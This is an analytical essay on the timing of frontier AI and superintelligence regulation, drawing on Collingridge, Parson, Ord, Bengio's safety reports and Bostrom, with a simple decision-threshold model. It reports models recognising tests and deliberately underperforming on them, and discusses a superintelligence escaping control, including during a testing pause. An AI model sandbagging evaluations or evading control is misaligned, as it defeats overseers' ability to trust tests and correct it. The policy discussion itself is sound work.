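Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they discuss Collingridge's answer to it. He wanted governments to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than try to predict better. A decision is easy to correct if people notice a mistake quickly, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo it cheaply. That favours keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones, even if that means losing some economies of scale.

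Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to change: long lead times, large units, heavy investment and a need for specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. Frontier AI has most of them. The huge data centres that make a frontier project easy for inspectors to find also make it expensive for its owners to abandon. Collingridge thought competition made technologies even harder to change, because rival companies or countries try to be the best at one technology and stop exploring alternatives.

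In another of his examples, electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and built large power stations to be safe. Consumers then used the plentiful supply, which seemed to prove the forecast right. AI companies could similarly make their forecasts seem right by building data centres ahead of demand and then looking for ways to fill them.

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Collingridge advised against any decision that people cannot take in small steps, and this would rule out releasing a superintelligence that might escape control. Delaying the release for a year is much easier to reverse, so his principle favours restraint here, although it also counts against a ban that nobody could lift. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide whom a technology affects or how those people should get a say. That is a serious gap, because superintelligence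 may affect everyone.

### Foreseeable harms and late corrections

The dilemma is less rigid than it sounds. In his review *Social Control of Technological Risks*, environmental law professor Edward Parson argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists already know what the fumes do. He thinks most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s involved such familiar harms.

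Control often came late in those cases, but it did come. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. Estimated yearly deaths from pollution by American coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 after regulators tightened the rules, even though the industry was deeply entrenched.

Scientists sometimes foresee a harm even when its mechanism is new. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that early researchers on ozone and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that their predictions led people to look for it.

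Biologists went further in the early 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified organism might spread out of control, so researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the risk, then resumed work under stricter laboratory rules. They knew very little about the danger, but a halt was easy to arrange because they were a small community that depended on public money. Parson counts this as a success but admits it may only have been luck.

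Some dangers from AI also take familiar forms. Police know how fraud works, and biologists know which germs to worry about. But nobody has experience of losing control of an AI system on a large scale. Parson finds that a new way of causing harm leads to more delay and conflict than a new technology does. He also names AI among the fields so loosely defined that a single rule may cover too much or too little. He counts late control as a success only if it comes before the damage is irreversible, and people dispute whether it would with superintelligence.

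### Four meanings of "most needed"

People who disagree about whether it is time to regulate AI may be thinking of different dates.

| Regulation is most needed when... | Date for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| the harm is greatest | Probably still ahead, but experts differ by decades |
| control is cheapest | Before people rely on a system: past for chatbots, now for superintelligence |
| interests are not yet entrenched | Before about 2023 |
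| few actors can build it | Now, and perhaps for a few more years |

The greatest harm could come from AI that is able to take over the world if it wanted to. Ord's median date for such AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. Lesser harms from AI, such as fraud, have already begun.

A rule is easiest to adopt when nobody has to give anything up. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, so withdrawing those systems would disrupt many people. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, so banning it now would not cause that disruption.

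The time before interests became entrenched has passed, even for superintelligence, because investors have already paid for data centres in the hope of building it. The politics weren't easy before then either, since hardly anyone would discuss a moratorium when Ord considered one around 2011.

**Few capable builders.** In 2012 a team in Toronto trained the leading image-recognition system on two graphics cards made for video games. A ban then would have upset few businesses, but inspectors would have had to monitor every computer science student. Fewer people could build leading models as development costs rose. Those costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues. But the compute needed to match any given model keeps falling, so more people can reach each level of capability a few years after a few companies first do.

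People already have a stake in AI, but governments can still regulate superintelligence before anyone depends on it and while few could build it. Both of these opportunities will end before the harm is greatest. Governments also have to allow time for lawmaking. If a country needs four years to get from a bill to working inspections, it has to start in 2026 to be ready for a danger that arrives in 2030.

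### Acting now or waiting

The choice between acting and waiting depends on four quantities:

- C, the cost of a rule that turns out to be needless;
- H, the harm if the danger is real and nobody controls it;
- p, the probability that the danger is real;
- k, the probability that control will still be possible later.

Suppose an early rule works, and that a government which waits will learn the truth but may be too late. If the danger is real, the government pays for a rule sooner or later, so only a needless rule counts as a cost of acting early. That cost is (1 − p) × C on average. The average cost of waiting is p × (1 − k) × H. Acting now is better when

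p > C ÷ (C + (1 − k) × H).

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a needless rule, and there is an even chance of controlling it later, the threshold for acting now is a 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%, chance that the danger is real. Above that threshold, a government should act now even if it thinks the danger is probably imaginary.

The table gives the threshold for a harm 20 times as costly as a needless rule and for one 1,000 times as costly.

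| Chance that control is still possible later | Harm 20 times the cost of the rule | Harm 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2% |
| 75% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold for early action in two ways. The loss is larger because it never ends, which moves the decision from the middle column to the right-hand one. People are also less likely to be able to control the harm later, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself, which moves the decision down the table. A repairable harm that people could probably still control later might justify early action only at a threshold of 50%, while an irreversible one could justify it at 0.1%.

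Thresholds that low deserve suspicion. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 0.1% or 0.01%, so the formula could seem to justify forbidding almost anything. It justifies an early rule only if the rule works and imposes little burden. Suppose an early rule would prevent the disaster 60% of the time and a later one 50% of the time. Acting early then adds only ten percentage points of protection, and the threshold for the smaller harm rises from 9% to 33%. If the early rule adds no protection, no probability of disaster is high enough to justify it.

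The benefits lost to a rule matter just as much. If AI would cure diseases that kill millions, a needless ban could be as bad as the harm it was meant to prevent. If the loss from a needless ban (C) equals that harm (H), and there is an even chance of controlling the danger later, the danger would have to be at least 67% likely to justify a ban. Much of the argument about superintelligence is about how large C is.

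### Acting on thin evidence

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called this choice an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities advanced suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the same description.

The 2026 edition explains why the evidence is still thin. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that some have deliberately done worse when tested. In one study, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Developers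 also know things about their systems that they don't have to disclose.

The survey makes no policy recommendations, but it describes companies acting on this kind of evidence. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, though nobody had shown that they would. Collingridge would probably have approved, because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm and the companies could remove them if better tests were reassuring.

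**Early precaution.** A government can require proof of safety before it has evidence of harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued for this because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Researchers had used GPT-3 widely for nine months before they discovered that it reasoned better when asked to think step by step. Abilities also spread quickly. An open model comparable to GPT-3 appeared about two years after it. If a regulator waits until a dangerous ability is discovered, thousands of people may already have it.

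Anderljung and Korinek would require a safety case for the riskiest systems because developers know far more than the regulator. They accepted that rules could become more reactive if progress slowed, but it has sped up. Parson adds that early controls have to be easy to tighten or loosen, and would give technical agencies more power to revise them. The drawback is that elected legislators would decide less.

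**Capability triggers.** A rule can also take effect only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without stronger safeguards. Companies call these "if-then commitments". Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with such commitments. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover and what happens at each threshold, and there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

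In the calculation above, a trigger makes a needless rule much cheaper, because developers pay only for testing unless the dangerous ability appears. It also means nobody has to guess whether the ability will arrive in 2028 or 2045. Training compute is easier to measure than ability, but it is a poorer guide to danger. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which a limit on training compute does not count.

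A trigger for regulation has to go off early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the necessary safeguards take a year to build. The ability will double three times while the developer builds them, so the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If legislators start writing the law only when the trigger goes off, and need three years, the ability will double nine times, and the trigger would have to be set at 1/512 of that level. A system that weak would alarm hardly anyone. The legislature therefore has to pass the law beforehand and have it take effect when the trigger goes off.

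The trigger also has no effect unless developers obey it. At present, developers mostly decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established way for anyone else to check that decision before a model is released. Unless the threshold is set in law, a company can also move it when its next model is about to cross it.

A government that waits for evidence of harm can aim its rules at problems that really exist. Waiting is reasonable for harms that are visible, limited and easy to trace to their cause, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants, but it is a bad way to deal with harms that nobody could repair. It also depends on people reporting incidents, which they often don't do, and it lets companies delay regulation by calling for more research.

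These approaches can be combined. A government could wait for evidence before regulating hiring software, set rules that take effect if AI becomes able to help with weapons, and ban superintelligence before anyone builds it. Reporting duties and inspections would help with all three, because they cost little and make it more likely that AI can still be controlled later.

### Whether there will be a warning

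Waiting to regulate and setting triggers for regulation both depend on danger growing gradually. Ord points out that with technologies such as cars and guns, people met weak versions first and learned from harms they could manage. If AI begins to improve itself, it might make five years' progress in one. The smaller failures that would normally prompt regulation might never happen, or come only weeks before a large one.

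Yet Ord also hopes that visible danger will bring the United States and China to an agreement. The two views are compatible, because he expects gradual progress but considers a sudden jump a serious possibility. They call for different policies, though, because governments can leave the hardest agreement until their leaders are frightened only if progress is gradual. If it is sudden, they will have to rely on the agreements they have already made.

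The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the kind of warning Ord has in mind. Amodei's call for pacing, the White House accord and the new agreements with evaluators all followed within about four months. That is fast by political standards, but almost all of it was voluntary, so companies responded more than legislators did. A worse incident might do more, but governments would have to hope that it was frightening enough to prompt action without being catastrophic.

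Ord compares planning for AI to planning for an eruption in a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, while others think it won't for ten years or more. The town should prepare for both possibilities rather than pick the forecast that suits its budget. It needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. For AI, the evacuation plan would be emergency powers to halt a training run, and the earthworks would be a treaty with inspectors, which takes years to negotiate.

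### What acting early can cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could find ways to prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years more. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Building it at once then gives people a longer life on average than never building it if

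(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The model compares building now with never building, whereas most supporters of a moratorium want to build later or leave the question open. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would end all of those deaths immediately, a year's delay is worth it if the extra safety work cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20%, researchers would have to remove only about one twenty-fifth of it in that year.

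In Bostrom's fuller models, some delay is also best in many cases. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often favors building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. In one version, researchers test the system during the pause, launching early if it passes and continuing safety work if it fails. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance. However, the pause comes too late if the system can escape while researchers are studying it.

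The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends on leaving out future generations. He notes that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he appears to have replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

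Early rules can also do harm by missing their target. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which developers fill in forms instead of doing useful safety work. An exemption for national security could push AI into military laboratories, where the public would know less about it. Parson says researchers easily got around earlier, clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell work as their methods changed.

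Supporters of a pause reply that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, which they see as a reason to design one well. But a government deciding whether to attempt a pause still has to account for the chance that it will fail. Supporters also think the danger of pausing too early was greater in 2023 than it is now.

A halt may also work and then never end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could harden into what he calls a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a needless rule has a 10% chance of becoming permanent and would then cost 20 times as much. Its average cost nearly triples, and the threshold for acting rises from 9% to 22%. For a harm 1,000 times as costly as the temporary rule, the threshold rises only from 0.2% to 0.6%, so the risk of permanence matters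 much less if extinction is at stake.

An expiry date would keep a moratorium from becoming permanent by accident, but companies would prepare for the day it ended. Legislators could instead name the people who will judge whether the conditions for lifting the moratorium have been met, and require them to publish a decision every few years. The Statement on Superintelligence does not say who would make that judgment.
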